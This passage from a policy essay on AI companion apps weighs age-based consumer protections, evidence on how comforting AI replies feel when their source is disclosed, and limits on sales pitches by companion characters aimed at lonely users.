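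Special rules for older people could also be insulting. Most people over 65 manage their money well, and younger adults fall for scams too. A bank that questions a 70-year-old about every gift to a friend treats age as evidence of incompetence. Companies could avoid this by offering spending limits and trusted contacts to everyone and by responding to signs of trouble rather than to age. Article 5 also avoids much of the problem because it restricts companies rather than older people.

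The objection about lost comfort is harder to answer. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people generally found AI replies more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, so honesty about the source reduces comfort. When the researchers labelled all the replies correctly, however, people felt equally heard by the AI and the humans, and much of the comfort therefore remained.

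These were short exchanges, and the reminder might upset an isolated person much more if they have talked to the same companion for a year. If Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, an app should avoid sending a reminder when a user has just said that nobody else cares about them. It could instead show a notice before a purchase, when the user most needs to know whose interests the character serves. A lonely user would lose even less from a ban on sales pitches by the character, because they could keep the voice, the name and the nightly conversation.
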